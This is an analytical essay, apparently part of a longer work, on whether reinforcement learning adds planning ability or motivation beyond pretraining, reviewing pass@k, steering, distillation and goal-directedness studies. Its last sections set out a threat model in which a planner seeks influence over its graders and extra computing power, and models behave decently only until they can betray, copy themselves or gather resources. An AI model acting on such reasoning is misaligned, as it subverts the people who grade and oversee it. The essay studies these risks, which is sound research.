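The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Since p is unknown, researchers draw n attempts (at least k of them), count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

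RL training can raise a model's pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, while its RL-trained version solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. The RL-trained model scores higher than the base model on pass@1 (30% versus 5%) but lower on pass@100 (50% versus about 99%).

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base and RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.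 The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

They also followed one model through GRPO training:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
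| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL produces a large gain at one attempt and a small but steady loss at 256 attempts. Three of the six RL algorithms tested left pass@256 on new problems slightly above the base model's, so the loss is not inevitable. But the largest of those gains was only 0.6 points, so none of the six clearly expanded what the model could solve.

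When k is large, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess and read the models' reasoning on the hardest ones left. The base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning on five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model did so on four of six. This is a small sample, but the results on programming problems followed the same pattern, and a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

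A later test with a newer model gave a similar result. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is one problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence by itself.

### Better answers without any training

If RL mostly makes a model's best existing answers more likely, a different way of sampling might do the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested power sampling, which they used to draw complete answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. If one answer was twice as probable as another, it became 16 times as likely to be drawn as the other.

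Power sampling weighs an opening by the complete answers it can lead to, whereas the common trick of lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to only one complete answer, which has probability 0.4, and another leads to two, which have probability 0.3 each. Lowering the temperature to the equivalent setting compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and picks the first opening only 16% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and picks it 61% of the time.

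Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du used an approximation. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then chooses which version to keep, mainly by comparing their probabilities under the base model. The program never checks whether the answer is right. The procedure used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

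These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on one attempt per problem:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, just sampling the base model at low temperature gives about two thirds of the improvement that RL gives, and power sampling gives 87%. Comparing an RL-trained model with ordinary sampling from its base model therefore overstates what the training added.

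Power sampling evaluates plans by a fixed rule that its programmers supplied, much as A* does. If it could replace RL everywhere, that would count against the motivation claim. But its rule favours plans that are already probable under the base model, which works against novel ones. Of the three microscope plans in the earlier table, engineers would try shrinking the laser least often, with a prior weight of 0.1 against 0.7 and 0.2 for the others. If those weights were the base model's probabilities, raising them to the fourth power would cut the laser plan's share from 10% to 0.04%.

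Power sampling also does less well on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B. RL raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling did not reliably beat always choosing the most probable token. Power sampling also made the model more likely to stop without an answer, so a higher length limit might have helped somewhat.

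### A few decisions

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that would make the base model perform like the RL-trained one. They ran both models on the same text. Wherever the models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the RL-trained model's token, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. The RL-trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the score rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from RL.

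The RL-trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The ability behind that part of the gain must already have been in the base model, since one word was enough to bring it out. But the later token choices contributed more. When the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models' choices differed, the score reached only 14.7%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit either.

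In this experiment, the RL-trained model processed every word and its outputs determined where to intervene, so the 4% figure does not measure how much of the skill came from RL. Similarly, a grandmaster who chose one move in 25 could win games for a weaker player, but choosing those moves would still require a grandmaster's skill.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, came to a similar result by changing the base model's internal state. Their method had four steps:

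1. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal state that made it write that kind of sentence.
3. As the base model wrote, they compared its next token with the reasoning model's.
4. Where the two differed, they read off from the reasoning model which kind of step was due, and pushed the base model in that direction.

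For four RL-trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method recovered about 76% of the gain on average over three sets of mathematics problems, while changing only 5% to 12% of the tokens. In further tests on two of the models, choosing the kind of step at random recovered only 20% to 28% of the gain, so the kind of step mattered. Pushing at random points in the text recovered 28% in the larger model and left the smaller one slightly worse than its base, so the timing mattered too. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has.

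The method recovered less of the gain on hard problems than it did on average. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it recovered 94% of the gain on school-level word problems but only 60% and 49% on the two harder sets. The drop was similar for the 7-billion-parameter model. RL may have added something on hard problems that a few directions cannot reproduce.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites Yue, Karan and Du, and Venhoff to support his view that LLMs get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. Their results support that view, at least for the models they tested. But if Venhoff and colleagues are right, pretraining teaches the individual moves, and RL teaches a disposition to make the useful one next. That disposition includes knowing when to check a result or drop an approach, which is very close to a motivation to plan well, in the sense used in the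 motivation claim. So RL looks like a source of motivation on the same evidence that suggests it adds little ability.

### Can reward reach further?

The Sokoban network learned to plan from reward without pretraining, so RL can create planning ability in some systems. Yue and colleagues point out that game-playing programs kept improving through RL with no obvious ceiling. They suggest that language models differ because there are far more possible texts than possible moves. Pretraining makes the search feasible by steering the model towards sensible text, but it also keeps the model from exploring far enough to find something new.

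Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace part of the problem to GRPO. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question when every sampled chain fails, so it almost never learns from the problems that would extend its range. With 16 chains per question, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts produces a success in about 1.6% of groups, and one that it solves once in a million attempts does so in about 0.0016%.

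To remedy this, they gave each model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems the model rarely solved and ten it never solved, and trained it on a teacher's worked reasoning for those 20. Then they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

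This is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reward, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the model had not produced. But the teacher gave only a few examples, which are very unlikely to have contained the solutions to the test problems. RL probably did much to turn those examples into a reliable skill. That is more than making the model's existing answers more likely, but less than discovering the skill without help.

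Longer training might also help. For *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems. As DeepSeek did with R1, NVIDIA periodically replaced GRPO's reference copy so that the model could keep changing. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics and by 54.8% on logic puzzles. The large gain on puzzles suggests that the model may have gained a new ability, but pass@1 would also rise if the model had only become more reliable at using an old one. Cai and colleagues cite other research in which long, carefully controlled RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

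There is also a theoretical reason to expect more from long runs. Practice on problems a model can sometimes solve may raise its chance of solving harder ones from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is often enough for it to start learning from them too. Repeating this many times could lead the model to plans that its original version would not have found in any practical number of attempts. The run in the table of training steps did not show this improvement, since pass@256 fell throughout, but it lasted only 450 steps.

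### Learning to reason by copying

Some models reason well without any RL of their own. In a method called distillation, developers train a smaller model to predict chains of reasoning from an RL-trained model, just as models learn to predict text in pretraining. DeepSeek used distillation to make small versions of R1.

Yue and colleagues found that one of these small models solved more problems than its base at every value of k they tested. Training the same base model with RL had not achieved this. Venhoff and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B solved 32.3% of a set of competition problems, while the version trained to copy R1's reasoning solved 94.0%. Part of the rise may come from learning to finish and present an answer properly, but the rise is far too large for that to explain all of it.

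In this case, steering the base model recovered only about 1% of the Llama model's gain and an average of 11% across the four distilled models, compared with 76% for RL. Venhoff and colleagues infer that copying teaches kinds of reasoning that the base model lacked, though they acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right directions. The two largest distilled models recovered more than the two smallest, perhaps because a larger base model can already do more of what the teacher does.

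Distilled models show that a system can learn to reason well without reward for its own successes. This refutes the strongest form of Byrnes's argument for learning by trial and error, at least for problems like these. The motivation claim could still be true, because it requires a learned disposition to favour productive thoughts but not any particular way of learning it. A model may acquire that disposition by copying thousands of well-timed changes of approach.

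Reward still played a part, because R1 went through RL before anyone copied it. In distillation, the trial and error happens during the teacher's training, just as pretraining relies on the trial and error of human engineers. Byrnes could also reply that a copy is unlikely to go far beyond its teacher.

Pretraining text may include reasoning written by earlier RL-trained models, which complicates every comparison with a base model. If it does, finding a plan among the base model's outputs would not show that the plan came from people or that it arose without reward.

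### Counting bits

Byrnes's example of a difficult proof in *Foom & Doom 2* also separates two kinds of later training. Each stage's gain in bits (the doublings counted earlier) is the base-2 logarithm of the new success rate divided by the old one:

| Stage | Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain in bits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
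| RL from human or AI feedback | 0.1% | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RL on reasoning | 1% | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

The 95% for pretraining is less than the 99% Byrnes claims, but the difference matters little because the share depends mostly on the starting rate. An untrained model choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would have a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of printing a particular 1,000-token proof. From that starting rate, pretraining would supply more than 99.9% of the bits. Doubling the proof's length would raise pretraining's share further, even if the extra text were padding. The calculation therefore measures how much text the model had to get right rather than how hard the plan was to find.

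The last few bits can also determine whether anyone sees the plan. At a success rate of 0.1%, a user needs about 1,000 attempts on average, and at 30% about three. A mathematician with a proof-checking program might tolerate 1,000 attempts, but the laboratory that wants a microscope has no program to check designs, and its engineers could not read 1,000 of them at forty pages each.

The gap widens when a plan has many difficult steps. Suppose it needs ten steps, each as hard as the proof in the example. If a program can check each step, the model needs about 10,000 attempts without RL and about 33 with it. If nobody can check the steps until the end, the chance of getting all ten right is 10⁻³⁰ without RL and about six in a million with it. RL then contributes 82 bits, which makes a practically impossible plan achievable with many attempts.

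The number of bits a stage of training contributes is a poor measure of whether that stage was necessary, since the search fails if any essential part is missing. Even if RL contributes only 5% of the bits, planning may still require it in practice.

Byrnes also argues that pretraining is important because later training changes a model's weights much less. He thinks RL on reasoning uses most of its computing power to write answers and makes relatively few updates, but he adds that his rule of thumb could stop holding if developers scaled RL up enough. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that RL's share of training was already growing, so older studies might soon be out of date. The worry is reasonable because the pass@k and steering studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and their results may not apply to the largest systems.

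### What a new theorem can show

Competition problems are a poor test of novelty because they have known answers and most can be solved with methods that many people have written about. A language model's proof of a previously unproved theorem is better evidence, because the model can't have memorized a complete proof. The proof might still be a small variation on a published proof of a different theorem, so a specialist has to judge how new its ideas are.

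A proof-checking program can confirm that each step follows from the last. A mathematician must also confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, and search for earlier proofs. Until someone has done this, a company's announcement is an unverified claim. The company's account of how the model found the proof needs a separate check, because a valid proof doesn't show how many attempts the model made or whether a person suggested the key idea.

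The number of attempts matters for the dispute about motivation because it helps show where the selection happened. When a checker rejects all but one of a model's million candidate proofs, much of the selection happens outside the model, as the evaluation claim allows. But if the model finds the proof in three attempts, something inside it must have favoured the useful ideas.

When a system has had both pretraining and RL, researchers cannot tell from a verified, original proof alone which stage gave it the ability to find that proof. They would also have to test the base model on the same theorem, with the same checker and computing power. If the base model also found a proof after 10,000 attempts, RL had made an existing ability more efficient. If it never came close, RL probably added something, though the base model might still have found a proof with a better sampling method.

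## Can motivation be measured apart from ability?

When a model fails to find a proof, it may lack the ability, or it may have stopped before using all the ability it has. This makes it hard to test whether planning needs motivation. Suppose the laboratory trains a second microscope planner with a weaker tendency to favour useful thoughts, and its designs are worse. The weaker tendency may be the cause, as the motivation claim predicts, but the new training may also have damaged what the planner knows about optics. The patients with brain damage raised the same problem, because an injury that took away their drive could also have taken away their ability to plan.

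A fair test needs a measure of motivation that doesn't simply rise and fall with ability. Such a measure is hard to make because we ordinarily define each in terms of the other. People have an ability if they would reliably succeed when they tried, and they are trying if they are using their abilities. A researcher therefore has to assume something about one to estimate the other.

### Comparing a model with its own best

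Everitt and colleagues assume that a short job takes less motivation than a long one. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, they test each ability that a larger task requires as a short job of its own. They then predict how well the model would do on the larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compare the prediction with what it does:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

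All three scores are averages, and the random score comes from choosing actions at random. A result of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tasks take place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In some tasks, the model has to measure the blocks. It can take any number of measurements, but the readings vary around the true height with a standard deviation of 10%.

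| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Work out the same two towers and build them | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
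| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers | All five |

To make building harder, each action in the plan-and-execute task had a 20% chance of turning into a random one. Each update from the simulated world also had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

For the information-gathering task, the researchers recorded the model's errors when it was asked only to estimate a block's height. A program then added errors drawn from that record to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the true height of the tower they made. The full-use score is the average of these tower heights over 10,000 repetitions.

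Two blocks chosen at random from a set of four make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17 cm. Suppose model A measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. Model B measures badly, so full use of its abilities would give 16.0 cm, and it averages 15.9 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.9/1.0, or 0.9, although its towers are lower than A's. The formula can therefore give a high score to a weak model that uses most of its ability.

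A goal-directedness value above 1 means that the researchers have misjudged the model's abilities, which can happen when the assumption about short jobs fails. If model A had been careless when its only job was to estimate heights, they might have put its full-use score at 16.0 cm, and its goal-directedness would have come out at 1.2. A model that underperformed on the short jobs by a smaller amount would just look more motivated than it was.

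### Models that stop measuring too soon

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough that they might have been due to chance. The clearest failure was in measuring, where every model took fewer readings per block when this was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task.

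Those missing readings make the model's rankings less accurate. If two blocks are 8.0 and 8.5 cm tall, a model that measures each once will rank them correctly about 67% of the time. Averaging 16 readings of each would raise that to about 96%.

Goal-directedness differed from task success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built as well during that task as they did when asked only to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect when asked only to build a given arrangement, but did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task.

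The measure was also fairly stable, ranking the models in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In a further test, the models had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell down partway through, and they could either start again or give up. Their willingness to rebuild followed the same order, except among the Gemini models.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better at information gathering when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. The effect was largest with five blocks, but even the encouraged model fell well short of making full use of its ability. The researchers report this test only for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two models with the least room to improve.

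### Laziness or bad planning?

A model could also do worse on a larger task because the conversation is longer, which often harms performance. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the short jobs one after another in a single conversation. Most of them did better this way than when they had the whole task to manage, so length does not fully explain the shortfall. (Gemini 1.5 Flash was partly an exception.)

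However, leading a model through the jobs also does some of its planning for it, because the model no longer has to decide what to do next or notice that an earlier step needs more work. The clues that helped the patient LD sort cards had the same drawback.

The researchers answer that the models nearly always understood how to approach the task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, went ahead without them and built a poor tower. It had evidently thought of measuring again, but it may have misjudged how unreliable a single reading was, which would be a factual mistake rather than a lack of effort. An experimenter could test this by telling the model how often a single reading gives the wrong order.

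Training may also have given the models other aims. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking 16 readings of every block. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A low score may therefore come from a strong motivation to do something else.

This ambiguity is especially a problem for the motivation claim. A motivation to plan well includes a learned tendency to check a doubtful step before building on it, which one could equally call a skill. Everitt's measure separates this tendency from the ability to estimate a height, but not from the ability to manage one's own work.

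The opposite combination, strong pursuit of a goal with little ability, also occurs. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested AI agents that operate a computer on tasks where continuing toward the goal would be unsafe, unreliable or impossible. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue in 80.8% of cases. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, did so in 84.4% and 88.8% of cases but completed the action in only 21.1% and 17.7%. Their low completion rates were due to lack of skill rather than caution. Lack of skill may also partly explain the high pursuit rates, because a model that doesn't detect a danger won't stop because of it.

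### Predicting a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper measures goal-directedness by how much ascribing goals helps with that prediction.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or right with equal probability. The researchers assume a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They then consider a family of imaginary mice that pursue this goal with different degrees of consistency and are otherwise as random as possible. Each chooses action a with a probability proportional to

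exp(β × expected utility of a)

When β is 0, the imaginary mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, it goes for the cheese more reliably. The measure uses the β that best predicts the real mouse's choices and compares the resulting predictions with those of a coin toss.

Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β gives the same 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does is

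0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

The figure for a coin toss is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because the measure captures only how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

The score of 0.19 mixes ability and motivation. One mouse might get the cheese 80% of the time because it is only mildly interested. Another might badly want the cheese but have a sense of smell that misleads it one time in five. If the researchers know only where the cheese is, both mice score 0.19. They can separate the two only if they also know what each mouse smelled, because they can then measure how well the goal predicts its choices given that smell. The mouse with the poor sense of smell always follows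 it, so its score rises to 0.69.

The score also depends on which goal researchers assume the agent has. MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small simulated world where an agent must reach a target square without being blown over a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, an agent that always acted optimally scored lower for that goal, because more ways of behaving would succeed. But when a program searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked like one that cared only about those.

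One of their theorems shows that if an agent can affect a later result only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier result as for the later one. Suppose the microscope planner can influence whether anyone builds the microscope only through the rating that engineers give its plan. A planner that wants the microscope built will then score at least as high for getting a good rating as for getting the microscope built. A high score for ratings therefore can't show that a planner has no aim beyond them.

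MacDermott and colleagues also warn against applying the measure to a language model's own text. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way scores as maximally goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does. For the measure to be informative, researchers have to choose a target outside the system's own actions, such as whether the microscope works.

### Looking for the agent's map

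Researchers can try to infer from a language model's internal state how it represents its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it acts. The model was given a text version of a square grid with walls and had to move to a goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The researchers compared each move with the best moves found by the A* search algorithm.

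The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it picked up the key in 17% of the runs with no door, where the key was useless, and 75% of its mistaken moves in those grids were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games. If so, a habit from training sometimes led the model away from the goal in the prompt.

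To reconstruct the model's map, the researchers trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state what each square contained. It was right about 70% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was much vaguer about walls. The researchers then asked whether a move that was wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one:

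| Wall density | Moves that were right in the real grid | Wrong moves that fitted the reconstructed map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves were consistent with the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

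The figure probably overstates the case. An agent has only four moves, and in an open grid two of them are often equally good, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The reconstructed map also explained the model's behaviour less well than the real grid did. On average, 82.5% of moves were right according to the map, compared with about 87% according to the grid. The researchers attribute this gap to forcing the map to show a single position for the agent and another for the goal when the model represented those positions less precisely. Allowing several candidate positions improved the fit, but with more candidates almost any move will suit one of them.

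They also looked for plans in the model's internal state. Another small network used the state just before the model reasoned to predict the next five moves, and was correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. With the state after reasoning, the network predicted the next move much better (66.5% against 41.5%) but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. Reasoning seems to have shifted the model's internal state from the whole route towards the next step.

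None of this proves that the map or the plan guides the model. When the researchers altered the internal state one layer at a time, at the places where they had read the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. By contrast, the Sokoban network took a different route when Bush and colleagues altered its plan.

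### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, and not a property of the system itself. Several of their counterexamples are variations on the mouse:

- There is no cheese in the grid, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other.
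- A stone takes the mouse's place. It cannot move, so its behaviour is the best it could manage.
- A black hole takes the cheese's place, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes.

These cases are weak objections to the measures. MacDermott's measure gives a score of zero whenever a system's choices cannot affect the supposed goal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so the mouse is as directed towards the cheese as it could be. But a score of zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal, and a researcher could look for evidence by putting cheese in the grid. Everitt's formula gives 0/0 for the stone, because full use of its abilities achieves no more than chance. A measure of effort can reasonably be undefined for something that can't do anything. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt's approach could deal with cases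 like these.

Their point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Its behaviour in one corridor fits all of these goals. Similarly, in MacDermott's cliff experiment, the same behaviour had different scores for a broad target and a narrow one. More tests can rule out some of the candidates (the experimenter could swap the cheese for another kind), but there will always be finer distinctions. Everitt's measure largely avoids this problem because the prompt states the goal and a formula scores the result, but it leaves out any goal the model was not given.

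With a second mouse, the calculation can become too large to carry out if each mouse chooses according to what it thinks the other will do and one of them may be bluffing. The same difficulty arises with a planner that anticipates how engineers will react to its plan, but not with one working alone on an optics problem.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognise it. This is a good reason not to expect a detector built for one model to work on another, but it is weak evidence against Arghal's method, which reads a single model's activity as it runs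 and looks for squares on a grid instead of an abstract goal.

Philosophers have had similar trouble with definitions. Tugby, of Durham University, discusses attempts to define goal-directedness by what a system would do in different circumstances, and finds it hard to give such a definition that isn't circular, trivial or open to counterexamples. Wanting in the behaviourist sense is also defined by what a system would do in different circumstances.

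A measurement can depend on a choice of goal and still be objective. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it against the track or against another train, but once that is settled, everyone should get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit; they do not call the measures useless. The claim about planning mainly needs to specify which goal is meant, because a planner could score high for finding a good design and low for getting it built.

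### Could such a score settle the claim?

If ability and goal-directedness varied independently, knowing how well a model could plan would not help us predict how fully it used that ability. The evidence so far is that the two can differ. GPT-4o was better at building than its performance on larger tasks suggested, and the small computer-using models pursued goals they couldn't achieve. Showing that the two vary independently would take far more models and tasks. Everitt and colleagues would ideally want hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

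Planning could require motivation even if the two varied independently across the models tested. A car's top speed is almost the same with a quarter of a tank of fuel as with a full tank, but the car can't move with an empty one. Similarly, planning ability might be unrelated to differences in motivation among models that all have a fair amount of it, but still be impossible for a model with none.

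None of these experiments involved novel plans either. Five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, so a model can list them all, and grid routes are a standard exercise. Everitt's method would be hard to extend to the microscope because its full-use score comes from testing each required ability separately. The crucial ability is noticing that a smaller laser would help. Asking the model about smaller lasers would reveal the idea, but without that question there would be no short task to test. The best of many attempts could serve as a rough estimate of what the model can do, but somebody would have to pick it out, which is part of the planner's work.

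A careless performance doesn't prove that a model can plan without motivation. A bored student who writes a decent essay has still favoured relevant thoughts over irrelevant ones, just for less time than she could have. Likewise, a goal-directedness of 0.67 means that a model fell short of its best, not that nothing steered it towards a good answer.

The formula could never identify a case of good planning without goal-directedness. Its numerator is how far the model's performance exceeds chance, so any model that reliably makes good plans scores above zero. A high score also does not show that motivation is present. A* would score 1 at finding routes because it always finds the shortest one, yet it has no learned disposition to favour anything.

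A decisive experiment would have to change the planner's motivation without changing its abilities. If researchers could identify whatever makes the microscope planner favour promising ideas, they could weaken it step by step, checking each time that the planner still answered questions about lasers and power budgets as well as before. The motivation claim predicts that the planner's novel designs would get worse until they were no better than those of a blind search. If the designs stayed good, that would be strong evidence against the claim, unless another part of the planner had taken over the same function.

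## Can the motivation be confined to producing good plans?

If that experiment supported the motivation claim, developers who wanted a good planner would have to build a motivated one, and they would hope it was motivated only to produce good plans. They would want it to work hard on the laser without caring whether anyone built the microscope, how much computing power it had next month or which engineers graded its work.

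### How a motive to plan could spread

Many resources outside a problem help a planner produce plans that get higher ratings. The microscope planner could benefit from unpublished data on lasers, more computing time and some influence over its graders. Resources such as money, knowledge and influence help with almost any goal, so systems with quite different goals may all seek them. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence.

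Suppose engineers approve 40% of the planner's designs. Extra computing time would raise this to 50%, a supplier's confidential data would raise it to 60%, and a say in who grades the designs would raise it to 95%. A planner that ranked its options only by their effect on the approval rate would first seek a say in who grades its designs. It would not need any special interest in power to do this, because the same means-end reasoning that leads from the goal of a sharper microscope to the subgoal of a smaller laser also leads from the goal of an approved plan to the subgoal of a friendlier grader.

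How far a planner would pursue outcomes in the world to improve its plan depends on what it can do. In a sealed computer, it can influence its graders only through the text of the plan. If it did obtain more computing time, it would have no use for that time after the engineers had graded the design. So the argument shows that a planner might pursue outcomes in the world as a means to a good plan, but not that it would still want them afterwards.

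Training could make such wants last, however. If extra computing time helps with microscopes, telescopes and cameras, training on all three would reinforce the habit of seeking it, as it would reinforce checking power budgets early. And if a learned value function doesn't separate means from ends, as Byrnes suspects, the planner could come to value computing time even when it has no plan to use it for.

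In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that RL on reasoning buys competence at an "exchange rate", and that developers pay in trustworthiness. He divides a model's behaviour into decent behaviour that would stay decent, decent behaviour that would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose, and everything else, such as incoherence and bad temper. He thinks pretraining produces far more real decency than sham, because decent behaviour in internet text is seldom a cover for something worse. He draws the proportions as pie charts, and invented numbers can stand in for them:

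| After | Stays decent | Decent until an opportunity arises | Everything else | Real to sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60% | 4% | 36% | 15 to 1 |
| Training on human ratings | 90% | 6% | 4% | 15 to 1 |
| RL on reasoning | 80% | 17% | 3% | about 5 to 1 |

Human raters remove most of the bad behaviour but can't tell real decency from fake, so the ratio of real to fake stays the same. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then rewards success by whatever means, and Byrnes expects the ratio to fall. He thinks companies can gain capability with less loss of real decency, for instance by fixing training tasks that a model can pass by lying. He doesn't know whether they can avoid the loss entirely, because almost any task would go better for a system that could secretly copy itself and gather resources.

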